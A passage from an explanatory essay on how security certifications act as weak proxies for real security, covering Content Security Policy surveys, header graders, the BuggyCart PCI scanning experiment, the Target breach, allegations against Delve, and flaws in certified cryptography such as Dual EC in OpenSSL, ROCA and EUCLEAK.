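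They ran four automatic checks on each policy. For the check on trusted domains, they first searched the index for unsafe addresses. They requested each suspected JSONP address with an altered value and recorded whether that value came back at the start of the response, so this part of the study was a behavioural test. They found 194,908 domains with JSONP addresses and, in a separate search, 101,330 domains that hosted AngularJS. The right-hand column below covers the 2,437 strict policies, which neither permitted inline scripts nor trusted every host.

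| Fault in the policy | Policies that limit scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|
| Permits inline scripts and has no nonce | 87.63% | None, by definition |
| Has no rule for plug-ins such as Flash | 9.4% | 14.28% |
| Trusts every host | 21.48% | None, by definition |
| Trusts a domain with an unsafe address | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Has at least one of these faults | 94.68% | 51.05% |

The result was even worse by host, as 99.34% of those with a CSP got no benefit from it against XSS. This figure covers every host with a policy, including the million shops and any hosts whose owners weren't trying to limit scripts. The shops don't explain the result, though. Only about 11,000 hosts had a policy that gave any benefit against XSS, and even if all of them were among the roughly 680,000 hosts that weren't shops, they would make up less than 2% of that group.

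"No benefit" means that the policy would not stop an attacker who had already found a way to inject something into the page. The study does not estimate how many of the sites had such a flaw. It also treats all JSONP addresses as equally dangerous, although only 39% allowed arbitrary code and the others only let an attacker call functions that the page already contained. However, the researchers looked for just two kinds of unsafe address, so they regard their count of unsafe lists as a minimum. The plug-in check matters much less now that Flash is gone, but without it at least 41.65% of the strict policies would still fail.

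The owners of the strict policies had avoided the obvious mistakes, but attackers could often get past these policies through someone else's server that the policy trusted. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of the policies with lists of that length. Of the 15 hosts that policies trusted most often, 14 had unsafe addresses, although two of these were a problem only in combination with another weak setting. An attacker could bypass 68% of all distinct policies using only the ten domains that exposed the most policies. Even if those ten had removed their unsafe addresses, an attacker could still have bypassed 66% of the policies through other trusted domains.

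Google's staff were recommending a keyword that they had proposed themselves and that Google's browser already supported, but their findings were unflattering to Google, which owned nine of those 14 hosts. They also describe their own failure with a list of trusted domains. In February 2015 Google gave Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, a policy that combined a nonce with trusted domains. Each change to the application or its libraries could break something, so the team made five major revisions that year. The list grew to 15 long entries and still had to include at least one JSONP address. It grew with every repair the team made to keep the application running, and nobody was trying to fool a check.

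### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The share of sites that send a CSP rose from 18.5% to 21.9% in a year, according to *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* covers a crawl of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026, when 819,002 responded and 170,057 sent a policy. CentralCSP's *State of the web* reports on 521,442 domains in 2026. Report URI and CentralCSP sell CSP services, so they have an interest in showing that most policies need work.

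| Survey | Sites with a CSP | What the next two columns count | Permit `'unsafe-inline'` | Use a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | 21.9% | Policies with a script rule | 92% | About 20% |
| Report URI, June 2026 | 20.8% | All policies | 46.8% | 24.7% |
| CentralCSP, 2026 | 22.0% | All policies | 37.1% | 5.4% |

The surveys report similar adoption rates but agree on little else. Much of the gap between the 92% and 46.8% figures for `'unsafe-inline'` comes from differences in what they count, so the gap doesn't show that its use halved in a year. Invicti's *The dangers of incorrect CSP implementations* (2026) states that the 92% applies only to policies that use `script-src`, and a great many policies contain no rule about scripts.

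The 92% figure for `'unsafe-inline'` also overstates the danger. Browsers that support nonces ignore the keyword when a policy has a nonce, and Chrome for Developers' *Ensure CSP is effective against XSS attacks* recommends including both so that older browsers can still run the page. Counting keywords therefore marks some good policies as weak. But if about 20% of the policies have a nonce, at least 72% must have `'unsafe-inline'` without one. A few of those may be safe because they list hashes (fingerprints of approved scripts), which also make browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'`. The comparable figure in 2016 was 87.63%, though that study counted each distinct policy once.

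Nonces have become more common since 2016, when they appeared in 0.92% of distinct script rules, but current estimates range from 5.4% to 24.7%. The two estimates for `'strict-dynamic'` also differ widely, at about 10% for HTTP Archive and 1.6% for Report URI. The crawlers visited different sets of sites, which may explain some of these differences.

HTTP Archive and Report URI counted keywords and did not test the trusted domains, so neither updates the 94.68% figure. CentralCSP found that only 4.4% of policies passed its own assessment, but this is not directly comparable with the figure from ten years earlier because its sample includes policies that never tried to limit scripts. The company also lists what a scan of headers can't detect, such as whether a site generates a new nonce for each response. A server that sends the same nonce every time would appear in these surveys as a user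 of nonces, although an attacker could copy the value.

### What header graders score

Header graders fetch a page, examine its security headers and give it a score or letter grade. One of the best known is the HTTP Observatory from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Under an older version of its scoring rules, every site started at 100 points, lost points for penalties, and could earn bonuses only if it still had at least 90. Since July 2024 the Observatory has been part of MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers.

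The Observatory does check what a policy contains. The developers of Whonix, an operating system designed for privacy, attributed their website's B grade to its CSP, which permitted inline scripts. They decided that fixing it was not worth the effort. Later they replaced the policy with a much shorter one that was just as permissive, and the score did not change. That was correct, because neither policy would have stopped injected code. But the grade combines CSP with several other tests, so the site still had a B, which to most people means "good".

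MDN's *Frequently asked questions* warns that an A+ does not make a site secure, since the Observatory doesn't test for outdated software or badly stored passwords, among other things. One of the Observatory's tests comes close to a presence check. It covers framing, where a hostile site displays another site invisibly inside its own page to trick visitors into clicking on it. A site passes if its CSP specifies which sites may frame it, even if it allows every site with an encrypted connection. MDN accepts any explicit policy because some sites want others to embed them. A database scanner has the same difficulty with public tables.

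Other graders also now check more than whether the header exists. Chrome's Lighthouse audits whether a CSP is effective against XSS. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security from the outside, flags policies that trust every host. *Goals of Content-Security-Policy (CSP)*, from its competitor Bitsight, lists the presence of `'unsafe-inline'` among possible checks. According to CentralCSP's *BitSight RAU25 and why CSP is now rated*, Bitsight checked for the header until July 2025, when it began to score how well a policy is written. But simpler tools still appear. YvonLabs' *HeaderCheck*, a small grader from 2025, classes each header as either "present and valid" or missing.

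A grader can catch `'unsafe-inline'` by reading the policy, but reading is less help in finding allowed domains that have unsafe addresses, the fault that defeated so many strict policies in 2016. SecurityScorecard's list of overly broad values consists of wildcards and whole protocols, so a policy that names one specific domain would not match it, however many unsafe addresses that domain has. A grader could compare the named domains with a list of unsafe ones, as the 2016 researchers did, but it would have to keep testing those domains because their owners can add an unsafe address at any time.

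A grade also puts pressure on site owners. In June 2017 Mozilla reported that use of CSP, and of a header that forces encrypted connections, had risen by about 50% within a few months of the Observatory's release. Other things may have contributed, and the figure shows only that more sites sent the headers. An owner who wants a better grade quickly can add a policy that permits everything the site already does, without breaking any pages. It is not known how many owners did this.

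The people who run graders also have to decide how much to demand. Security Headers, another free tool, used to withhold its A+ from any site that permitted inline styles, the code that sets colours and layout. Helme explains in *A balanced approach* that it dropped this rule because he had asked the security community for evidence and found no credible case of an attack through injected styles. He also wanted a standard that every site would benefit from reaching, not the strictest one possible. He does, however, call permitting inline scripts "obviously dangerous". Dropping the rule on styles is an exception to the accumulation of countermeasures that Herley describes.

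### The case for a weak policy

Many weak policies were never meant to stop XSS. In HTTP Archive's data, two complete policies account for 41% of the CSP headers on mobile pages. Both make browsers switch to encrypted connections, one also forbids framing, and neither includes rules for scripts. They should not be counted as failed XSS protection, and the 94.68% figure from 2016 rightly excludes such policies.

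Weichselbaum and colleagues give this argument little weight, replying that an attacker who can run scripts in a page can get around every other restriction, and that sites had other good defences against framing and unencrypted content anyway. The first point is true, but a framing attack requires no injected code, so a rule against framing protects a site that has no XSS flaw, whatever its policy says about scripts. The second point is stronger, since an older header, X-Frame-Options, also blocks framing. In 2016 that made a policy without script rules largely redundant, though not useless.

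Even simple CSP rules can fail. Browsers ignore a framing rule if the site puts it in the page's code instead of in a header. HTTP Archive found this mistake on just over 2% of the mobile pages that put a policy in their code.

The other defence is that a weak policy can be the first step towards a strict one. Report URI says nearly every policy starts with `'unsafe-inline'`, because removing it means finding every inline script on every page, and a missed one can break the site. Keeping `'unsafe-inline'` is a rational choice for a site owner who has no list of those scripts. The company recommends report-only mode, in which browsers block nothing but send the owner a report of each script the policy would have blocked.

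It is harder to establish whether sites go on to take the next step. Report URI's crawls found about 1,400 sites with a CSP in 2016 and 170,057 in 2026, so nearly all of today's policies are less than ten years old. The high share with `'unsafe-inline'` could come from a steady flow of new adopters, even as older ones improve. Roth and colleagues used a better method for this question, following the same domains over time, and they describe a long struggle to introduce rules on content. Experience with email is also discouraging. DMARC, a setting that tells mail services what to do with forged messages, has a monitoring mode too, and 51.4% of the sites with a DMARC record in Report URI's crawl had not moved beyond it.

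Some evidence suggests that deploying CSP fully is worthwhile. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* says XSS fell from 30% of Google's bug bounty payments in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and attributes the drop to the company's move to CSP. Report URI sells CSP services, however, and the share could also have fallen because payments for other kinds of flaw rose. Still, the claim is consistent with the 2016 researchers' forecast, based on hundreds of XSS flaws in Google's internal records, that nonce policies would stop a large majority of them.

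A site owner can test a strict policy without breaking the site by sending a nonce policy in report-only mode while still enforcing the site's rule against framing. Once the reports no longer include any of the site's own scripts, the owner can enforce the nonce policy too.

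## Payment-card scans that certified shops with planted flaws

An online shop that takes card payments can't ignore the card industry's security scan as easily as a site owner can ignore a poor grade from a free header tool, because the shop's bank may ask for proof that it passed. The shop chooses and pays the company that runs the scan. In a 2019 study, three researchers built a shop full of known flaws, ordered scans of it, and recorded which flaws remained when each scanner certified it.

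### What the card industry requires

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council. The Council maintains the Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, whose 12 requirements range from firewalls to staff policies. Merchants must show their bank that they comply to keep the account that receives their card payments.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, explain that only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year may need an on-site audit. Most others fill in a questionnaire themselves and have their internet-facing systems scanned. A company on the PCI Security Standards Council's list of Approved Scanning Vendors, which had 97 companies in April 2019, must run this scan at least every three months.

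According to the PCI Security Standards Council, an external scan generally passes if it finds no flaw that scores 4.0 or higher on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, and no fault that causes automatic failure, such as a default password. A merchant who fails fixes the flaws and rescans until the scan passes. The Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and a penetration test, in which a person tries to break in, to picking the lock.

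The scan sends requests to the running shop, so it is closer to a behavioural test than a check that only reads settings. But it can't check how the shop stores its data. For example, PCI DSS forbids merchants to keep a card's security code after a payment, and an outside scanner can't detect whether a shop obeys. The questionnaire, which the merchant answers, covers such matters. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version for merchants.

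### Who pays for the scan

In its guide, the Council advises merchants to contact several vendors and select a suitable one. The services in the study cost between $59 a quarter and $2,995 a year. A pass protects the merchant's account with the bank, and the merchant has to spend time or money on every flaw it must fix to get one. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a vendor might therefore earn more by being less strict, while a rigorous one might lose customers who are tired of failing.

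Merchants have some reason to want a strict scan, since a breach is expensive and the card brands may fine a merchant whose non-compliance led to one. But they will struggle to find out which vendors scan strictly. Some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish benchmark results, which is why the study numbers its scanners instead of naming them.

The vendor also rules on objections to its own findings. Tenable's *Disputes*, a scanning vendor's documentation, says a customer can argue that a finding is wrong or that other measures make up for it, and a certified engineer then accepts or rejects the argument. Some such procedure is necessary because scanners do raise false alarms, but it means that a company decides whether its own paying customer passes.

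The Council is the main check on vendors. It approves a vendor only after testing its scanner on a site with known flaws, and it told the researchers that it routinely warns vendors or removes them from the approved list after complaints from their customers. Complaints are probably better at exposing scanners that raise false alarms than scanners that pass flawed sites, because a merchant who has just passed has little reason to complain and may not know that the scanner missed anything.

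### The BuggyCart experiment

The test shop, BuggyCart, was a modified version of OpenCart, a popular open-source program for running online shops. It had accounts, a shopping cart and a checkout connected to a dummy payment service. The researchers added 35 flaws that they could switch on or off. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, including 26 that the rules required merchants to fix. The researchers included the other six flaws, which concerned stored data such as unencrypted card numbers, to show what no outside scan can check.

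The researchers first ordered a scan from each service as ordinary customers, with every planted flaw switched on. They then fixed only what the scanner required for a pass, scanned again, and counted the flaws that remained. Four of the six scanners had the Council's approval. The researchers added the other two because they had found site owners using them. Scanner4 ran on Scanner1's infrastructure, so those two share one set of results.

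All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The table covers 28 of the 29 detectable flaws. It omits a firewall test that the study appears to count inconsistently in its totals, so Scanner6 has 19 remaining flaws here and 20 in the study.

| Scanner | Price | Approved | Flaws fixed before the pass | Left because the scanner missed them | Left although the scanner saw them | Seen and left against the rules |
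|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner5 | $250 a year | Yes | 13 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Scanner1 and Scanner4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 10 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Scanner6 | $59 a quarter | No | 9 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Scanner3 | $67 a month | No | 3 | 21 | 4 | 2 |

### Missed flaws and tolerated flaws

All six scanners missed the same seven flaws. Two allowed SQL injection, in which text typed into a login form runs as a database command. Another allowed cross-site scripting by letting a customer put code in the "first name" field. The shop also accepted logins over an unencrypted connection, allowed very short passwords and unlimited guesses, and showed visitors its crash reports.

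Beyond these seven, the scanners' results differed widely. Only Scanner2 detected that the shop loaded scripts from other companies' servers without checking whether anyone had altered them. Scanner5 missed a certificate issued for the wrong domain, which can help an attacker impersonate the shop. Scanner3 missed every fault in the shop's encryption and certificates.

The scanners sent between 23,912 and 147,038 requests each, which the researchers take as a sign that they were probing for flaws such as SQL injection. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the seven flaws. Two commercial ones found none, the open-source w3af found the unencrypted login, and the open-source ZAP found one of the two SQL injections. Finding such flaws from outside is hard, so switching to another scanner might not have helped a merchant much. Missing the unencrypted login is less excusable,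 because a scanner can detect it by opening an ordinary connection and checking whether the site redirects to an encrypted one.

Technical difficulty can't explain why scanners certified a shop despite flaws they had reported. All six scanners detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the open internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines. Only Scanner2 and Scanner5 required a fix. The other four listed the open database as a minor or informational finding and issued the certificate. Scanner6 did so even though it also found that the database administration tool still had its default login.

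A vendor can be lenient without hiding anything, because whether a shop passes depends on how severe its flaws are, and the vendor's scanner assigns the severity. The industry needs better detection to catch the flaws that scanners miss, but a bank could have caught the flaws that vendors reported but tolerated by reading the scan report. Rahaman and colleagues doubt that banks and card brands do this well, because millions of reports and questionnaires arrive every quarter.

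The experiment doesn't establish why the vendors tolerated these flaws. They may have wanted to keep customers, or they may have thought the flaws were minor. But choosing a lenient vendor let a merchant get certified with fewer repairs, 10 with Scanner1 or Scanner4 instead of 21 with Scanner2. Price was a poor guide to strictness, since the $250 service required more repairs than the $2,995 one.

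Scanner2, the strictest, also produced a false alarm in its experimental test for SQL injection, which sent altered values to a page and checked whether the response changed. To let customers switch currency, BuggyCart copies the page's address, including any altered values, into a hidden field. The scanner reported the resulting difference as a flaw. The researchers changed the harmless code to get their certificate, but both real SQL injection flaws remained in the login forms. A merchant under pressure to pass would probably have done the same and might have believed the shop was now safe from SQL injection.

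Five sets of results from one artificial shop can't show how often scanners fail in general, especially since the researchers picked vendors partly by what they could afford. But one example would have been enough to show that an approved scan can certify a seriously flawed shop.

### The survey of 1,203 shopping sites

The researchers then wrote their own scanner and ran it on 1,203 real websites that take card payments. It tested for only 17 of the 29 flaws and sent few requests, to avoid disrupting the sites. By May 2019 it had found at least one violation on 94% of the sites. On 1,031 sites, or 86%, at least one violation was serious enough that the site should not have passed.

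The most common of these disqualifying violations, found on 760 sites, was loading outside scripts without an integrity check, which uses a fingerprint of the script to let the browser reject altered versions. An attacker who changes such a script can steal card details, but first has to find a way to change it. Even if this violation is excluded, the published counts imply that between 43% and 66% of the sites would still have failed. The lower figure includes only the 520 sites with two or more disqualifying violations. The higher figure adds the 271 sites that failed without this violation.

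| Disqualifying violation | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scripts without an integrity check | 760 | 63% |
| One or more of four security headers missing | 276 | 23% |
| Server reveals its software version | 256 | 21% |
| No redirect to an encrypted connection | 169 | 14% |
| Outdated remote-login software | 112 | 9% |
| Database port open to the internet | 59 | 5% |

Some of these tests are proxies too. The survey's scanner checked for security headers and judged the remote-login software by the version number the server reported. It found 59 open database ports but no database that accepted the default login, so the open ports alone don't show that outsiders could get into the databases.

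The 86% figure also doesn't measure how often approved scanners wrongly pass shops, because the researchers did not see the sites' certificates. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since merchants need one to work with a bank. But the Council has since extended the scans to merchants who send customers to another company's payment page or embed one in their own. Its *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors* notes that the requirement is new to these merchants. Some of the 1,203 sites may therefore not have needed a scan at the time, and others may have broken the rules without their banks noticing.

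### Target and the claim that no compliant firm is breached

In late 2013 attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Its chief financial officer told the Senate that its systems had been certified as compliant "as recently as September 2013", Digital Transactions reported. According to *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), the security company Trustwave had given Target a clean review weeks before the theft began, and had previously given one to at least six other companies that later suffered breaches. We can't tell whether six is a high number without knowing how many clients Trustwave cleared.

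According to Comodo, a security vendor, banks that sued over the breach claimed that Trustwave had scanned Target's network on 20 September and reported no vulnerabilities. Trustwave denied responsibility, and IBTimes UK's *Card Security Firm Trustwave Denies Responsibility in Target Data Breach* reported that one of the banks had filed to dismiss its own claims. The claim about the scan remains an allegation.

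The industry usually responds to such cases by saying that the breached firm was not compliant at the time of the breach, even if it had been certified. eWeek gives a milder version, explaining that certification means only that a company had the required controls at one point in time. This is reasonable, because a company can change its network the day after an assessment.

The stronger reply, that compliant firms do not get breached, is unfalsifiable in Herley's sense if people treat the breach itself as proof that a firm was not compliant. The claim is then true by definition, and no breach can count against the standard. If people instead compare the firm's systems with the written requirements, an investigator could refute the claim by finding a breached firm that met them all.

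Target offers evidence of the second kind, in two accounts of weak security that don't rest simply on the fact that a breach occurred. Days after the breach became public, the company hired Verizon to probe its networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained an internal report of the results and wrote that nothing would have stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every cash register in every store. A Senate Commerce Committee report also suggests that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems.

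Even so, the barriers between Target's systems were probably already missing when the assessors certified its network in September, because a large retailer is unlikely to have removed them in the ten weeks or so before the first thefts in late November. Either this weakness broke the rules and the assessors should not have certified Target, or a company could comply with the standard and still leave every cash register within an intruder's reach.

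The industry's reply has another problem. If 86% of shopping sites have a disqualifying violation, as the survey suggests, an investigator who examines a breached shop will very probably find one, even if the violation had nothing to do with the attack. To learn whether compliance protects anyone, assessors would have to examine breached and unbreached firms in the same way, ideally without knowing which had been breached.

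### What PCI DSS version 4 changed

Version 4.0.1 became the only active version of the standard at the end of 2024. Version 4's new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Two of the changes concern scans.

One extends external scans to merchants who redirect customers to a payment provider or embed its payment form. The Council added these merchants because attackers were breaching them "at alarming rates". The provider handles the card details, but someone who controls the merchant's page can tamper with the link to the provider.

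The other change requires the scanner to log in to the systems it examines inside a company's network, so that it can read their settings, software and permissions. In *A Risk Based Approach to Vulnerability Management in PCI DSS*, the Council says that scanning without a login misses many vulnerabilities. Systems that cannot accept a login are exempt, and WithPCI, a third-party copy of the standard, lists some network appliances, mainframes and containers as examples.

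A scanner that logs in can detect outdated software and weak settings directly instead of inferring them from outside. It is less likely to find an SQL injection in a shop's own code, because that flaw lies in how the program handles what customers type. Neither change alters who chooses and pays the external scanning vendor. No one has published a repeat of the BuggyCart experiment under version 4, but the researchers have released the test shop as open source, so others could run one.

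### The allegations against Delve

Outsiders can test a website scan by buying one. Rahaman and colleagues left on-site audits out of their study partly because they could not experiment on them without an auditor's cooperation. A dispute that began in March 2026 concerns a different kind of audit, called SOC 2, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data.

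Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain such reports. An anonymous post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, accused it of selling fake compliance. The writer claims to work for one of several hundred Delve clients that were emailed about a leak of their audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the main charges. Audit conclusions allegedly existed before the auditor's observation period had ended, and reports allegedly marked controls as effective without evidence that anyone had reviewed access rights, kept logs or tested incident response. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports reportedly used the same template.

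Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and what critics call pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a later statement quoted by Infinity Compliance. Several clients have nevertheless announced that they are moving to competitors, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Lovable among them. These departures do not establish wrongdoing or show whether Lovable's own controls worked. The published accounts rest on the leak and DeepDelver's analysis of it, not on a ruling by a court or regulator.

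Delve's answer is stronger on some charges than on others. Reports on similar companies, prepared with the same software, could easily share nearly all their wording even if nobody skipped a test. But templates do not explain a finished test result that predates the evidence for it, if that is what the files contain. Even if Delve never signed a report, the auditors who did may have approved conclusions they had not checked. The leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could still have checked the conclusions before signing. The auditors' working papers and the dates when clients submitted their evidence would show whether that happened.

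## Certified cryptography that was weak or did not work

Certifying a cryptographic product is much more work than scanning a shop. It can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the evaluators may be able to inspect the product's design and code. Governments issue passports and identity cards with chips certified this way. Even so, some certified products have generated keys that strangers could work out or leaked secrets through the timing of their calculations, and one contained a component that failed whenever anyone used it.

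### What the evaluators examine

FIPS 140 is a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs documents and generates keys. The American standards agency NIST and its Canadian counterpart run a programme to validate modules against the standard. An accredited laboratory verifies that a module meets requirements that NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* calls "testable", and the programme then reviews the laboratory's report. The requirements apply to US federal agencies, so a vendor that wants to sell to them has good reason to seek validation.

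Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products of any kind. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the usual steps. The vendor writes a Security Target, which defines what the evaluation covers and which requirements the product should meet, and collects evidence that the product meets them. A laboratory checks the product against the Security Target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national authority then issues the certificate, which usually includes an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the vendor's claims more closely, but the claims may be modest.

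According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the scheme's main assumption is that a correct development process will most likely lead to a secure product. The scheme therefore uses an expensive process as a proxy for security. The highest levels also require formal verification of the product's specification, but not of the code that implements it, which leaves the same kind of gap as the proof for SSH did.

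### Known-answer tests

Much of the automated testing consists of known-answer tests, in which the tester gives the module a fixed input and compares its output with the known correct answer. For example, any correct implementation of the hash function SHA-256 turns the input "abc" into a string that begins with ba7816bf. If the programmer has left out a step, the output will almost certainly be different. Catching such errors is useful because a faulty encryption program may be weak, and other people's software may be unable to read its messages.

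A known-answer test runs the code, so it shows more than a presence check does. But it only confirms that a legitimate operation gives the right result, and it doesn't include anything an attacker would try. It also doesn't measure how long the operation takes, which can depend on a secret key. If the module behaves differently in normal use, the test covers only the code that runs under test.

Tests can also miss predictable keys. To get a repeatable answer from a random-number generator, the tester must supply the starting value, or seed, that would normally come from an unpredictable source. The test can show that the generator processes a given seed correctly, but not that the real seeds are hard to guess.

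Some of Taiwan's national identity cards had weak RSA keys even though the cards were certified. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key, but finding them is normally infeasible. If two public keys share a prime, however, a computer can quickly find it by calculating the greatest common divisor of the two products. In *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues recovered the primes of 184 keys out of more than two million in the national database. According to the project's website, SmartFacts, 46 of the keys were divisible by the same prime, and the chip's random-number generator often got stuck in a short cycle, such as 0 0 1 repeated.

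The chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, and the card had a FIPS 140-2 certificate at Level 2 of 4, according to SmartFacts. Fewer than one key in 10,000 was known to be weak, so a laboratory that generated a few hundred keys on sample cards would probably have found nothing wrong.

### The Dual EC generator in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a widely used open-source cryptographic library with a FIPS-validated module. On 19 December 2013, OpenSSL's project manager, Steve Marquess, announced a fatal bug in one of the module's random-number generators, Dual EC. Stephen Checkoway and Matt Green of Johns Hopkins University had discovered that the generator did not work at all in normal use, even though it had passed the official algorithm tests "several hundred times", on many platforms and in many separate validations.

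The bug was in a safety feature. In normal use, a generator has to compare each block of output with the previous one, in case it has got stuck. The first block has no predecessor, so the module generates an extra block that it keeps only for comparison and does not output. The module should then have updated the generator's internal state, but the line of code to do so was missing. If the calling program supplied additional input, as OpenSSL did automatically, the generator produced the same block again and the safety feature stopped it.

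The known-answer tests missed this because they ran in a test mode that did not discard the first block of output. The module needed that mode to pass, since the expected answers start from the first block, and in that mode the generator worked correctly. The team and test laboratories had discussed several ways to implement the comparison. But OpenSSL had effectively lost an earlier validation over this feature, and Marquess says the programme "abhors novelty of any kind", so the team used a method that evaluators had accepted before.

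Validation also explains why the module contained Dual EC, a generator that nobody used. A validation took a year on average, and OpenSSL had to wait years between validations, so the team had an incentive to include as much as possible each time. One sponsor asked for everything in the relevant NIST standard, which included Dual EC.

Marquess printed the one-line fix in the notice. He called it "of academic interest only", because the module would no longer count as validated if its source code changed at all. OpenSSL decided not to fix the bug and began the formal process of removing the generator instead. Some companies had obtained certificates for rebranded copies of the module, and those copies had the same bug unless the companies had found and fixed it.

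The rule against changes is reasonable, because a certificate describes the code that a laboratory examined and even one new line can introduce a flaw. But the rule also applies to fixes for severe vulnerabilities, so customers who must use validated software have to keep the version with the known flaw until retesting is finished. In this case, the delay did no harm because nobody could have been using the generator.

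A working version of Dual EC would have been more dangerous, because whoever chose the two fixed curve points it depends on may be able to predict its output. LWN remarked that a generator that doesn't work may be the best defence against this back door. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* notes that Shumow and Ferguson warned about Dual EC in 2007. The standard allowed implementers to generate their own points, but OpenSSL learned from its laboratory that a validated module had to use the suspect ones. NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013. Until then, a module that implemented it correctly would also have passed validation without being secure, because the standard itself was unsafe.

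### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

The German company Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure chips. Its library for generating RSA keys was in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found in 2017 that every prime the library generated had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen or more primes, depending on the key length. Only k and a are random. The second term is the remainder when 65537 to the power a is divided by M. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes that divide M, so the chip spends less time on candidates that are not prime. The researchers think Infineon probably chose the form for its speed.

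Suppose, for example, that M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes larger than 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12. The library could generate 227 (210 + 17) and 499 (2 × 210 + 79), but never 223 (210 + 13), because 17 and 79 are among those 12 remainders and 13 is not. In a real 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of randomness, 37 in k and 62 in a.

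The keys were still valid, because both numbers were prime and their product had the right length. They could encrypt and sign correctly, so a test that generated a key, encrypted a message and decrypted it again would have passed. The random-number generator was not at fault, since the formula would produce primes from the same small set even if k and a were perfectly random.

To factor a key, the researchers adapted an algorithm by Coppersmith that can find a prime from about half its bits. The algorithm can also work from the prime's remainder when divided by a large enough number. An attacker can guess a, calculate the remainder and run the algorithm to search for the rest. The full M leaves far too many values of a to try, but M is much larger than the algorithm needs. The researchers replaced it with one of its smaller divisors, which leaves fewer remainders to guess. In the example,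 replacing 210 with 30 reduces the 12 remainders to 4.

| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest price on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.063 |
| 1024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10²⁵ years | $8.13 × 10²⁷ |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10⁹ years | $3.66 × 10¹¹ |

These are worst-case estimates, and the average is half as much. An attacker can divide the work among many processors, so 1,000 cores would need at most 51 days for a 2048-bit key. 3072-bit keys are harder to factor than 4096-bit ones because the library used the same M for 3072-bit keys as for 2048-bit keys, so a smaller share of each prime was predictable.

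Estonia's identity cards used 2048-bit keys, and a public lookup service let anyone fetch them. The researchers randomly sampled 130,152 citizens and found 71,417 vulnerable keys, or 55%. All 4,414 keys they sampled from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were also vulnerable, but none of the 30,471 keys for mobile phones were. Citizens used the cards to file tax forms, manage companies and vote.

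An attacker could forge a cardholder's signature without touching the card. Forging the signatures of 1,000 citizens would have cost about $20 million on average on rented computers, but someone with plenty of their own hardware would have paid at most $944 per key for electricity. The researchers do not report that anyone did this. According to their disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), they confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys across all uses. They withheld the details of the attack for two weeks. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) use this as a case study of how quickly others can develop an attack from a limited disclosure.

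The researchers had no access to the library's code. They generated many keys on the chips, divided the keys' primes by small numbers, and found that some remainders were too common. A certification laboratory could have done the same. The researchers say that even the certifiers received only the compiled library, not its source code.

The fast method of generating primes also makes affected keys identifiable. The product of two such primes always leaves one of the same few remainders, as 227 × 499 does in the example. An ordinary 512-bit key has about one chance in 2¹⁵⁴ of matching. The check takes microseconds and needs only the public key, so an issuer can run it on every card it has produced.

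### EUCLEAK and some 80 evaluations

Seven years later, another part of Infineon's library turned out to leak secret keys. Roche (2024) demonstrated this in *EUCLEAK* on a YubiKey 5, a small device used to log in to websites. The device contains a secure element, a chip meant to protect its secrets even from an attacker who has physical access to it.

The YubiKey proves that it is present by signing a challenge from the website with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip chooses a new random number k, the nonce, and calculates

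s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where h is a hash of the message, d is the private key, N is a public constant and r is derived from k. The signature consists of r and s. An attacker who knows the message and learns k for just one signature can rearrange the equation to get d.

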